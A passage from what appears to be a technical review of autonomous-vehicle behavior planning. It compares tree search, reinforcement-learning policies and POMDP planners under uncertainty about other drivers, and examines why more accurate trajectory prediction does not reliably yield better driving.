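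Bernhard and colleagues changed only one parameter, headway, in one maneuver. They did not test longer headways, which in theory cause needless waiting. All drivers in a set behaved alike and followed the formula that the planner assumed, so none swerved, hesitated or waved the ego vehicle in. The planner also kept its assumed headway fixed, whatever the rear car did.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that a policy trained on one kind of driver can outperform a tree search among those drivers but lose safety faster when the drivers change. It does not show that trained policies are more fragile in general.

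### Replacing human drivers in a zip merge

The second BARK experiment used recorded traffic from a merge in Germany, where cars from the two lanes take turns under the zip rule. Bernhard and colleagues replaced one or more of the human drivers with a model, while the other cars repeated their recorded movements. The models were IDM, MOBIL (a lane-change rule), and the single-agent tree search, which used IDM to predict the other cars' movements. They ran each model with four minimum distances between cars, from 2 to 5 meters, without tuning it for the scene.

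Of 68 runs, 10 ended without a collision. The table gives the collision-free runs for each model. IDM cannot change lanes, so it replaced only drivers who did not need to.

| Drivers replaced | IDM | MOBIL | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 65 (left lane) | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Car 67 (left lane) | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Car 66 (must change to the left) | – | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Car 68 (must change to the left) | – | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
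| Two or more cars | 0 of 4 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

When IDM replaced car 67, it avoided a crash only with a minimum distance of 4 or 5 meters, which happened to leave enough room for a merging car. When MOBIL replaced car 66 with too small a minimum distance, it sped up and merged ahead of car 65. Even when that lane change succeeded, a collision followed at the end of the scene because the cars were now in the wrong order. The tree search handled car 68's lane change with all four settings but failed whenever it drove a car in the left lane, because nothing in it required the cars to take turns.

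Some of these crashes came from the replay itself, since the recorded cars could not brake for a car that merged out of turn. Others happened because the planner had no rule requiring it to follow the zip order, so it could merge out of turn even with a perfect forecast. *Modeling and Testing Multi-Agent Traffic Rules within Interactive Behavior Planning* (2020) addresses the missing rule by adding formal traffic rules to tree search in BARK. It also replaces the replayed cars with ones that follow IDM and MOBIL.

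In the zip merge, the tree search's prediction model was also wrong, but in a different way from the lane-change test. It assumed that other cars would adjust to the vehicle ahead, when in fact they did not adjust to anything. Bernhard and colleagues conclude that tree search without an accurate prediction model leads to crashes here as well. They did not test an RL policy in the zip merge, so the experiment cannot add to the comparison between search and training.

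### Caution in a trained policy

The same research group developed several methods for coping with drivers whose behavior is uncertain, one of which predates BARK. In *Addressing Inherent Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll (2019) trained policies to turn at a T-junction among drivers who were either passive or aggressive. Aggressive drivers did not brake for an ego vehicle in their lane.

Their version of Q-learning, a form of distributional RL, estimates the whole range of an action's possible total rewards instead of only the average. The car then chooses by a more pessimistic measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR):

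CVaR = average of the worst α share of outcomes

They set α to 0.7, so the policy chooses the action with the best average over its worst 70% of cases. Suppose that accelerating hard earns 80 points in 95% of cases and causes a collision, scored at −1,000, in the other 5%, while accelerating gently always earns 20. The plain averages are 26 and 20, so an ordinary policy accelerates hard. Over the worst 70% of cases, the averages are about 3 and 20, so the policy with α = 0.7 accelerates gently.

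With an even mix of driver types, this rule reduced collisions from 1.68% to 0.70% of test runs. The average crossing time rose from 5.2 to 6.2 seconds, mostly because the car waited much longer in one scenario, a right turn into a line of vehicles. In that scenario, collisions fell from 1.15% to zero and the crossing time rose from 7.0 to 10.8 seconds. A second risk measure performed about as well in the other scenarios but left the car waiting at that junction in every run.

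Testing used the same mix of drivers as training. CVaR thus helped with uncertainty about which known type of driver was approaching, but the experiment did not test types missing from training. The CVaR rule also reduced collisions, from 2.10% to 1.18%, when every driver was aggressive in both training and testing. The driver type was certain in that case, so the extra caution must have compensated for imperfect learning. Distributional RL is still used for this purpose, and *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) builds on it.

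Hart and Knoll instead added a safety check to their crash-prone merging policy. Before the policy may act, the car simulates the next second several times. In each simulation, one nearby car ignores all other traffic and either brakes at 2 m/s², holds its speed or accelerates at 2 m/s². If the policy causes too many collisions in these simulations, a simple rule-based driver takes over. With no simulated collisions allowed, the policy drove 76% of the time, and the car reached its goal in 99.8% of test episodes and never crashed.

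Some of the large improvement over 32% may come from the fallback. Hart and Knoll describe it once as a lane-following model and once as MOBIL, which can change lanes by itself, and they do not report how it performs alone. Their figure of 99.8% is also impossible for the 250 episodes they describe, since a single failure would give 99.6%. The method does show that a trained policy can have the main advantage of search, which is that an engineer can add a new kind of driver to the imagined scenes without retraining the network.

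### Searching with several kinds of driver in mind

For tree search, Bernhard and Knoll (2020), in *Robust Stochastic Bayesian Games for Behavior Space Coverage*, replaced the single assumed driver with a set of hypotheses. An engineer picks a measurable quantity, such as headway or desired speed, and divides its plausible range into intervals. As the planner watches a car, it updates the probability that the driver belongs to each interval. The value of an action is then

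sum over intervals of (probability of the interval × value under the worst behavior within it)

Averaging across intervals keeps the car from treating every other driver as dangerous. Because the search assumes the worst case within each interval, it does not have to sample every possible headway.

The first test of the method used an abstract crossing with nine vehicles. A planner that assumed the worst over the whole range mostly ran out of time. The interval method had no collisions and, with 16 intervals, succeeded as often as a planner that knew how the other drivers behaved. The informed planner had some collisions, because a search with a limited budget can miss a bad outcome even when its model is correct.

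They then tested the planner in BARK on a lane change in which five driver parameters varied at once. Its hypotheses covered only one or two of these parameters, yet its success rate over 200 trials came close to that of the informed planner. The planner succeeded more often when the hypotheses were intervals of desired speed, but changed lanes faster when they were intervals of headway. Covering both quantities required 256 hypotheses and brought no benefit, perhaps because there was too little evidence to distinguish so many.

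In the later study *Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving*, Bernhard and Knoll (2021) included the control that the original BARK test lacked. They ran the same planner twice in the same traffic, once with 16 hypotheses about headway and once with the drivers' true models. The planner also had an explicit risk limit, which capped the share of driving time it could spend closer to other cars than a formal safe distance allows.

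The informed planner had no collisions in a freeway merge or a left turn. The planner with hypotheses began to collide once the limit reached 60% of driving time. A high limit makes the car's safety depend on the forecast, because the car no longer keeps the distance at which a wrong forecast does little harm. Since the two planners differed only in the information they had, these collisions came from prediction error. Each setting had 100 scenarios, so zero collisions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The planner needed 20,000 iterations per decision, and Bernhard and Knoll did not aim for real-time speed.

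The doctoral thesis *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bernhard, 2022) compared planners with and without the worst-case rule at only 1,000 iterations. In the freeway merge, the rule cut the share of driving time with another car inside a half-meter margin by about 5 percentage points when the planner knew the true driver models, and by 1 to 2 points when it had to rely on hypotheses. The rule therefore helped most when there was no model error. In that case, its benefit came from finding dangerous futures early, which the 2,000-iteration search in the first BARK experiment had failed to do.

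In all these search experiments, the planners' hypotheses about other drivers came from the same formula that moved the simulated cars. The planners had to estimate a driver's parameters but never encountered a driver the formula could not describe.

### Comparisons since 2025

A literature search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the BARK comparison by building an online search and an RL policy on the same drivers and then testing both on the same deliberately changed drivers. Several recent papers cover parts of this comparison.

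The closest study is *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark of how well driving methods generalize to different behavior in other cars. One method, PDM-Closed, is a rule-based planner that tries 15 IDM trajectories with different target speeds, forecasts other cars at constant velocity for 4 seconds and carries out the best-scoring option. Another is a policy trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), another RL algorithm. The paper describes the policy as prone to overfitting to its training opponents, which agrees with the BARK result. It describes PDM-Closed as overly cautious because it cannot change lanes. A hybrid uses the planner by default and switches to the policy only when all 15 options score zero, so the policy drives in the hardest situations, where unfamiliar behavior may matter most.

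*Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026) moved its methods from an intersection to a freeway merge without retraining. Model predictive control, like tree search, plans ahead with a model and replans at every step, but it finds each plan by numerical optimization. The two methods based on model predictive control succeeded in 83.3% and 87.8% of the hardest merges. In the version that included an RL policy, speed behavior learned at the intersection could interfere with the optimizer's search for a gap. This supports the idea that planning transfers more easily than a trained policy does, but the road layout changed along with the traffic, so the result does not isolate the effect of different drivers.

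Other evidence favors trained policies. In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a merging policy was tested in 500 scenarios with three kinds of traffic: cars driven by the same kind of policy, IDM cars, and cars that held a constant speed. It had no collisions or failed merges with the first two kinds, but its record with constant-speed cars was not perfect. The IDM results show that a trained policy can still perform well when the driver model changes, but they include no search-based planner for comparison.

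*Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) tested a search-based planner that assumes an IDM-type driver and estimates the driver's parameters while driving. The planner makes small probing movements to find out who will yield before a merge zone of about 15 meters ends. In a hardware test, a person controlled the yielding, so the assumed driver model was wrong, but the planner still coped. Probing raised the success rate but required more control effort. Without it, the car could merge only if it was already next to a driver who would yield.

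*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) compared sixteen textbook planners with UniAD, a driving network whose planner was trained to imitate recorded driving. In a photorealistic closed-loop test, nine of the sixteen outscored UniAD's own planner while using the same perception. The best achieved a driving score of 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner. Its advantage was greatest with stationary and oncoming cars and disappeared when other cars steered at the ego vehicle.

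## Planning for a range of driver types on a freeway

In the BARK comparison, the tree search kept one assumed headway regardless of how the rear car behaved. A planner can instead start with a range of possible drivers and narrow it for each car as it observes how that car moves. Sunberg and Kochenderfer measured how much this helps and how a wrong range affects the planner.

### Three lane changes in 1,000 meters

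The ego vehicle starts in the right lane of a four-lane freeway and has to reach the left lane within 1,000 meters. Covering that distance at 120 km/h takes 30 seconds, and the vehicle makes a decision every 0.75 seconds, so it has 40 decisions in total. Up to ten other cars drive nearby, using IDM to control their speed and MOBIL to decide when to change lanes. Each driver has eight hidden traits, and each trait lies between a timid and an aggressive value.

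| Trait | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed | 100 km/h | 120 km/h | 140 km/h |
| Headway | 2.0 s | 1.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Gap at standstill | 4 m | 2 m | 0 m |
| Maximum acceleration | 0.8 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Politeness | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Braking limit for a new follower | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Gain needed to change lanes | 0.2 m/s² | 0.1 m/s² | 0 m/s² |

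Suppose the ego vehicle pulls in 25 meters ahead of another car when both are doing 97 km/h. Under IDM, with these values and an exponent of 4, an aggressive driver brakes at 0.8 m/s², a normal one at 3.3 and a timid one at 4.2. The timid driver brakes hardest because they want a gap of 58 meters and suddenly have 25.

An attempt counts as unsafe if any car brakes harder than 4 m/s² or slows below 54 km/h. The reward is 1 for reaching the left lane in time, minus a penalty λ for each unsafe step. Sunberg and Kochenderfer tried five values of λ from 0.5 to 8. They ran 5,000 simulations for each planner at each value, so the standard error of any rate is at most 0.7 percentage points. They plotted how often each planner reached the lane against how often it caused an unsafe situation.

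No vehicle can crash in this simulation, because IDM and MOBIL drivers avoid collisions by design and the ego vehicle may not choose an action that leads to one. Sunberg and Kochenderfer excluded crashes because they found no suitable model of how people drive just before a collision. The results therefore show how often a poor forecast makes someone brake hard, which is only an indirect measure of danger.

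### Estimating a driver's traits

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem with hidden variables, such as these traits. The planner keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden variables, and updates it after each observation.

The update uses a particle filter. For each nearby car, the filter holds up to 5,000 particles, each of which is one guess at the driver's traits. At every step it runs IDM and MOBIL with each guess, compares the predicted speed with the speed the car actually reached, and gives the guess a weight:

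weight = 1 − 2 × |speed error| / maximum acceleration, or 0 if that is negative

If the guess was also wrong about the car's lane change, the filter multiplies the weight by 0.05. It then draws a new set of particles, favoring those with high weights.

In the cut-in above, an aggressive driver would lose 0.6 m/s in one step, a normal one 2.4 and a timid one 3.2. If the car loses 0.7 m/s, the aggressive hypothesis gets a weight of 0.9 and the other two get zero. One such observation nearly settles the driver's type, but it comes after the lane change that the planner had to evaluate. Cars on an open freeway mostly cruise near their desired speed, so observing them reveals little beyond that speed. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, an earlier version of the study, identified this as the main obstacle to estimating how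 a driver will react to the ego vehicle.

### Five planners with different assumptions

All five planners use a form of Monte Carlo tree search but differ in how they treat the hidden traits. To see the effect in a simplified example, suppose the ego vehicle needs one more lane change, λ is 2, and the driver behind the gap is equally likely to be timid or aggressive. Merging earns 1 if the driver is aggressive and −1 if timid, because a timid driver brakes hard. Falling back to a later gap earns 0.6 on average.

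1. The first planner assumes that everyone is normal. A normal driver would brake at 3.3 m/s², which is within the limit, so the planner expects to earn 1 and merges. On average it earns 0.
2. The second treats differences between drivers as random noise, as if each driver drew new traits at every step. It correctly values merging at 0 and falls back. However, it would still fall back after the rear driver had followed closely for ten seconds, because in its model past behavior says nothing about the next step.
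3. The third uses the particle filter but plans for the average of the belief. Halfway between timid and aggressive is normal, so it merges too. It chooses correctly only once the filter has largely settled on one type.
4. QMDP works out the value of each action separately for many drivers sampled from the belief, then averages. Merging is worth 0. Holding position for a step appears to be worth 0.8, since QMDP assumes that it will know the driver's type by then and can choose between 1 and 0.6. If the rear car just cruises along, the step reveals nothing, and the planner may hold again.
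5. POMCPOW, a search method for POMDPs, also simulates what the ego vehicle would observe after each action and how the belief would change. If some maneuver costs 0.05 and exposes the driver's type, POMCPOW values it at 0.75 and may choose it. QMDP never pays for information that it expects to get free.

The last method needed a new algorithm, POMCPOW. Sunberg (2018), in *Safety and efficiency in autonomous vehicles through planning with uncertainty*, found that leading online methods could not solve some problems with continuous observations. Speeds are continuous, so two simulated observations almost never match. A search that opens a new branch for each observation ends up with one hypothetical driver per branch and plans as if that driver's traits were certain. POMCPOW limits the number of branches and keeps many weighted particles in each. Bernhard and Knoll acknowledge that the search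 behind their interval method may have the same defect as the earlier methods and find only a QMDP policy.

QMDP remains attractive because its sampled futures are independent after the first action, so a computer can search them in parallel. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used this to build search trees 227 to 1,073 times faster than a serial planner, and to plan within milliseconds on the nuPlan benchmark. However, the other cars follow fixed paths in each sampled future, so the planner allows for uncertainty about where a car is going but not about how its driver will respond to a merge.

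### Reaching the lane against hard braking

The planner that assumed normal drivers often reached the left lane but caused many unsafe situations. The one that treated differences between drivers as noise could be very safe but never succeeded in more than 80% of attempts. Compared with these two, POMCPOW typically either halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half.

Planning for the average of the belief usually beat both baselines, though it remained overconfident. QMDP did better still. POMCPOW beat QMDP only in some cases, which Sunberg and Kochenderfer attribute to a task where the car does not need maneuvers that lower its reward to gather information. The driver model probably contributes too, because a driver who follows IDM ignores a car edging toward the lane line, so the car learns nothing about the driver by edging over.

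The better planners' gains depended on whether drivers' traits were correlated. When one number, aggressiveness, determined all eight traits, the three planners with a filter could infer the rest from a car's cruising speed, and they came close to a planner that was given the true traits. When the traits were independent, POMCPOW clearly beat QMDP, QMDP clearly beat planning for the average, and all three fell well short of the informed planner. Independent traits also allow more extreme drivers. In the cut-in above, a driver who is timid in everything except maximum acceleration would, by the formula, brake at 10.5 m/s², which is harder than the simulated cars can physically brake.

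The 2017 version measures the possible gain when driver traits are independent. It had no distance limit and measured the time to reach the left lane. When both planners averaged 0.5 hard brakes per attempt, the one that knew the drivers' true traits took 9 seconds less (50%) than the one that assumed normal drivers. When both averaged 10 seconds, knowing the true traits led to 0.4 fewer hard brakes per attempt (also 50%). A POMDP search achieved about half of this improvement, while planning for the single most likely driver was barely better than assuming normal drivers. The POMDP search ran 2,500 iterations per decision and the other planners ran 500, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

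Raising λ, the penalty for unsafe situations, did not always make the car safer. For two of the planners with poorer driver models, one increase in λ raised the share of unsafe attempts, even though hard brakes per kilometer fell. Sunberg and Kochenderfer attribute this to a more cautious car staying on the road longer before it reaches its lane, which leaves more time for events its model cannot predict.

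### When the assumed range is wrong

In all the results above, the planners' assumed distribution of driver traits was correct. Two further tests changed the simulated drivers but not the assumptions used by QMDP and POMCPOW.

The first test varied how strongly drivers' traits were correlated, from independent to fully determined by aggressiveness. Some planners assumed that the traits were independent, and others assumed that aggressiveness determined them all. Performance did not fall abruptly when the assumption was wrong, and assuming full correlation helped when the traits were fully correlated.

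In the second test, Sunberg and Kochenderfer varied how extreme the drivers were. They kept the normal values fixed and multiplied the distance from normal to each extreme by a factor between 0.2 and 2. The planners always assumed headways between 1 and 2 seconds. The true headways ran from 1.4 to 1.6 seconds at a factor of 0.2, and from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds at a factor of 2, where half of them lay outside the assumed range.

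When drivers varied more than the planners assumed, success fell considerably, both in absolute terms and relative to a planner that was given the true traits. When drivers varied less than assumed, the planners lost little compared with the informed planner. This comparison is useful because changing the factor also changes how difficult the traffic is.

Much of this asymmetry comes from the particle filter. If the assumed range is too wide, the filter still contains particles close to the real driver and discards the others as evidence comes in. If the range is too narrow, the filter has no particle near a driver with a 0.5-second headway, and more observations cannot add one. Sunberg and Kochenderfer therefore recommend assuming a wider range than the true one. Researchers train policies among varied drivers for the same reason.

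The test did not reach the limits of this advice, because the assumed range was never more than five times as wide as the true one. A much wider range would spread the same particles and search iterations more thinly. Bernhard and Knoll found that success at their abstract crossing declined when they used more than 16 hypotheses per driver, apparently because the probabilities became unstable.

Widening the range of driver types also helps only with drivers whom the formulas can describe. All the simulated drivers followed IDM and MOBIL, even those with extreme traits, and none had intentions such as heading for an exit. Sunberg and Kochenderfer call the driver model the study's main weakness and suggest replacing it with one learned from data.

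### Inferring local driving style

*Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Vasudevan, Peri and colleagues, 2024) kept IDM but fitted its parameters to nuPlan's recordings from four cities, choosing the values that best reproduced the recorded positions. The last column below shows the IDM formula's results with those values for a car following another at the same speed.

| City | Gap at standstill | Headway | Maximum acceleration | Maximum deceleration | Desired gap at 36 km/h |
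|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.0 m | 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | 7 m |
| Boston | 1.0 m | 1.5 s | 2.0 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | 16 m |
| Singapore | 2.5 m | 1.5 s | 2.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 17.5 m |
| Las Vegas | 1.0 m | 0.5 s | 1.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 6 m |

Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that Boston drivers tailgate more than Pittsburgh drivers, which matches the smallest gaps they measured in the recordings. The fitted parameters support this only at speeds below walking pace. At 36 km/h, the desired gap in the Pittsburgh model is less than half that in the Boston model. Several combinations of the five parameters can probably reproduce the same positions about equally well, so parameters that forecast positions accurately may not describe how people drive.

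Styles also varied within each city, so Vasudevan and colleagues fitted parameters to each recording and grouped the results into 16 styles. They then trained a neural network, BehaviorNet, to recognize the style from a map and two seconds of traffic history. Their planner, AdaptiveDriver, modifies PDM-Closed mainly by forecasting other cars with IDM and the inferred parameters instead of assuming constant speed.

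On nuPlan's harder test set, this raised the score in reactive traffic from 75.2 to 78.9 out of 100. A version of BehaviorNet based on the four cities' parameters reached 78.0, so most of the gain did not require the finer styles. On the standard set, the score rose from 91.8 to 93.5. The reactive cars in these tests also follow IDM, which favors a planner that forecasts with the same formula. With replayed human traffic, the score on the harder set rose from 65.1 to 73.3. None of these comparisons separates the benefit of recognizing a driving style from the benefit of no longer assuming constant speed.

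BehaviorNet performed well in cities missing from its training data. Its largest score drop in reactive traffic was 0.4 points, in Pittsburgh. On a smaller test set, its inferred parameters scored 95.35, and parameters fitted to the recording itself scored 95.47. Better estimates of IDM's parameters could therefore raise the score very little. Further gains would have to come from other changes, such as modeling lane changes or different driving styles within a scene.

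### Planning for the worst case

All these methods assume that the right parameters exist somewhere in the model. Robust planning drops this assumption. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, developed a version of MCTS that allows the real probabilities to differ from the model's by up to a set budget, and plans for the worst case within it:

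value of an action = worst average reward + γ × lowest average value of the next state that the budget allows

The estimate at the root of the tree provably approaches the true worst-case value at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations. Quadrupling the number of simulations therefore roughly halves the error, as in ordinary MCTS. The guarantee covers only worlds within the budget, and the proof does not show how the error depends on the number of states and actions or the depth of the tree.

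The tests included no driving. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid with holes, and sometimes slips and moves in a random direction. The table compares ordinary search with the most successful robust version, which measures the budget by Wasserstein distance. Unlike total variation, this distance accounts for how far apart two outcomes are.

| Slip rate in the model | Real slip rate | Success, ordinary search | Success, robust search |
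|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 71% | 72% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 97% |
| 10% | 30% | 41% | 68% |
| 30% | 10% | 15% | 58% |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 32% |

Robust search did much better in most rows, including those where the model was correct, and its lead there cannot come from tolerating model error. When the real slip rate was 30%, both methods did far better with a model that ignored slipping than with the correct one. Much of the failure must therefore come from the search itself, perhaps because random slips multiply the number of futures it has to examine. Robust search plans better in this game, but the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from robustness to model error.

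Even a small budget can change a driving decision. Suppose a merge has a 95% chance of a reward of 1 and a 5% chance of a serious conflict with a reward of −10, while waiting always gives 0.2. The merge averages 0.45, so an ordinary planner merges. If the budget allows a worst case in which 5 percentage points of probability move from success to conflict, the merge's average falls to −0.1 and the robust planner waits, whether or not the extra danger is real.

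Dam and colleagues call their formulation overly conservative and measured how much this hurt its performance in a betting game. Their planner assumed a 60% chance of winning each bet. It did better with small budgets when the real chance was 60% or more, and with large budgets when the real chance was lower.

A planner can consider a wide range of driver types without being this cautious. QMDP and POMCPOW average over the range, so an extreme type counts only in proportion to its probability, and observing a driver can rule that type out. Pure worst-case planning still causes delays when the planner has better information about the drivers. At Bernhard and Knoll's crossing, such a planner usually ran out of time even when it was given each driver's true range.

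## When better predictions do not produce better driving

In several experiments, cars that used a higher-ranked prediction network drove no better, and sometimes worse. Engineers train these networks to forecast where each nearby road user will be over the next few seconds, and rank them by how closely the forecasts match recorded movements. Much research on prediction relies on the idea that more accurate forecasts lead to better driving, and the planners in the previous section did drive better when their assumptions about other drivers were closer to the truth.

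### Scoring a forecast

The usual score is average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between forecast and actual positions:

ADE = (1/T) × sum over t = 1 to T of √((xₜ − x̂ₜ)² + (yₜ − ŷₜ)²)

Here x and y are the road user's actual coordinates, x̂ and ŷ are the forecast ones, and T is the number of time steps. If a forecast of the rear car is off by 1, 2 and 3 meters after one, two and three seconds, its ADE is 2 meters. Many networks output several forecasts for each road user. A variant called minADE uses only the forecast closest to what happened, usually out of six.

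ADE does not measure the direction of an error. In the lane change from earlier sections, a forecast that puts the rear car 2 meters too far back scores the same as one that puts it 2 meters too far forward, but only the first makes the gap look larger than it is.

Benchmarks compute these scores in open-loop tests. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) criticizes these tests for leaving out the planner that would act on the forecasts. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) criticizes them for missing errors that compound as the car drives.

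### Eight predictors and two planners

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ADE indicates how well a car will drive. The tests used SUMMIT, a simulator that fills maps of real roads with dense traffic of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Of the eight predictors tested, one assumes constant velocity, one assumes constant acceleration, two look up similar movements in past data, and four are neural networks. All the predictors that needed data got it from SUMMIT, so unfamiliar traffic cannot explain their results.

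Each predictor supplied forecasts to two planners, which controlled only the ego vehicle's speed along a 50-meter path. The simpler planner, RVO, rules out velocities that would lead to a collision and picks the remaining one closest to its target. Like POMCPOW in the previous section, DESPOT is a tree search for problems with hidden variables. It accounts for uncertainty about other road users and for their reactions to the ego vehicle.

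For each combination, Tran and colleagues ran 50 scenarios and averaged three measures into a driving score between 0 and 1: the share of time spent within about a meter of another road user, average speed, and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

Lower average displacement error (ADE) on recorded data did not reliably mean a higher driving score. In one comparison, a nearest-neighbor method had about twice the error of LaneGCN, a neural network, but the cars using them scored 0.765 and 0.764. With the DESPOT planner, cars tended to drive better when their predictors had larger errors, but the trend was not statistically significant.

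Tran and colleagues then measured ADE during the drives themselves, comparing each forecast with what the simulated road users went on to do. Lower error measured this way went with better driving much more consistently. Based on their figures, the correlation between error and driving score went from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO, and from +0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always went with proportionally better driving, and the change covers 77.0% of the distance to −1 for RVO and 70.3% for DESPOT. They attribute this change to what they call the dynamics gap.

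### How a forecast changes the traffic

The dynamics gap is the difference between the traffic in a recording and the traffic that arises when the car acts on its own forecasts. It exists because the ego vehicle's path is fixed in a recording, but on the road it depends on the forecast, and other drivers respond to it. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the right lane and could move into a gap between two cars in the next lane. If one predictor forecasts that the rear car will close the gap, the planner stays in the right lane, and the rear driver keeps following the car ahead. If another predictor forecasts that the gap will open, the planner moves in, and the rear driver brakes because the ego vehicle is now 8 meters ahead. Only the second predictor then has to forecast a braking driver. A recording contains at most one of these scenes.

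The figures of 77.0% and 70.3% are not shares of a total. Tran and colleagues calculated the effects of other factors in the same way, and for RVO, switching from a single forecast to the best of several changed the correlation by 0.70. The effects add up to well over 100%, so they must overlap.

The correlations also rest on only eight predictors, so each has to be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlation for RVO meets that threshold, but the one for DESPOT, which Tran and colleagues themselves call unsatisfactory, does not.

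Prediction error may be both a cause and a result of poor driving. When a car brakes erratically, other road users react in ways that are hard to forecast, which can raise the error measured during the drive.

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch on a larger scale in *Measuring What Matters*, where they ran three learned predictors with one planner in 9,059 recorded driving scenarios. For every predictor, the car tended to drive worse in scenes where the forecasts were more accurate, with correlations between accuracy and driving score of −0.34 to −0.40. These correlations compare different scenes, so they do not show that better forecasts make driving worse. Slow, dense traffic, for example, may be easy to forecast but hard to drive through.

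Da and colleagues argue that a predictor should cover every plausible maneuver when a scene is critical, and that accuracy is enough in other scenes. A score built on this principle had a weak positive correlation with driving performance, between 0.18 and 0.27. When the score measured only how widely the forecasts spread, the correlation was strongly positive for one predictor and strongly negative for the other two.

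### Accuracy and speed

Forecasts take time to compute, and a tree search may need many of them for each decision. Tran and colleagues measured the effect by varying how long DESPOT had to plan. At 30 Hz, the simulation ran in real time. At 3 Hz, the planner had ten times as long for each step, and at 1 Hz thirty times.

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Score at 30 Hz | Score at 3 Hz | Score at 1 Hz |
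|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (neural network) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, constant velocity scored 0.753 and HiVT 0.616, although HiVT's prediction error on recordings was about a third lower. A planner that requests forecasts one after another can get about 33 from constant velocity in a thirtieth of a second, but only one from HiVT. DESPOT therefore had a much smaller search tree to base its decisions on when it used HiVT. With more time, the differences shrank, and at 1 Hz the LSTM network slightly outscored constant velocity. HiVT still scored 0.008 lower than constant velocity, but over 50 scenarios that difference may be chance.

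RVO needs only one forecast per step, so its results were the same however much time it had. How much a slow predictor hurts performance therefore depends on the planner's design, and also on the hardware. A planner that replans every 0.1 seconds and needs one round of forecasts each time can use a network that takes 0.024 seconds.

Constant-velocity forecasts are also hard to improve on over very short periods. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² is only 2 centimeters from its constant-velocity forecast after 0.1 seconds, but 18 meters from it after 3 seconds. *Driving is a Game* compared constant velocity with a learned predictor 0.1 seconds ahead, the replanning interval on the nuPlan benchmark, and constant velocity was more accurate in every kind of simulated traffic. Its advantage was smaller when a neural network trained on human driving controlled the other cars than when they followed IDM.

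### Planners that cannot use a better forecast

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested several predictors, each with two planners, in 50 nuPlan scenes where the ego vehicle and another road user were on course to reach the same point at nearly the same time. The first planner uses only the most probable future of each road user. The second, a contingency planner, prepares a plan for each of several futures but makes all the plans begin the same way, so the car can wait to choose until the other road user's intention is clearer.

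The table gives nuPlan's overall score, where 1 is best. The perfect forecasts came from the recordings that moved the other road users.

| Forecasts | Network size | Single-future planner | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | – | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| MTR | 65.2 million parameters | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 million parameters | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 1.5 million parameters | 0.585 | 0.790 |
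| Simple kinematics | – | 0.697 | 0.748 |

The contingency planner did better with every learned predictor than with simple kinematics, but the single-future planner did no better with the best learned predictors, at least by overall score. Even with perfect forecasts, the single-future planner crashed in 12% of the scenes, compared with 2% for the contingency planner, so those crashes must have come from the planning.

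Both planners drove at least as well with MTR-Mini, a version of MTR with 86% fewer parameters, as with the full network, even though MTR-Mini's prediction errors on recordings were slightly larger. Its advantage is uncertain, however, because the difference in crashes was small. The contingency planner crashed in 8% of scenes with MTR and 2% with MTR-Mini, a difference of three scenes.

The single-future planner did worst with Autobot, whose forecasts changed most from one moment to the next. If the most probable future switches between "turns" and "goes straight" every tenth of a second, this planner has to replan each time, and the car jerks. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between forecast consistency and driving performance. The two studies used different planners, which may explain the disagreement.

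Low average displacement error (ADE) did not guarantee good driving even in this log-replay test, where other drivers follow their recorded paths and cannot react to the planner. Their reactions therefore cannot be the only reason ADE is an unreliable guide to driving performance.

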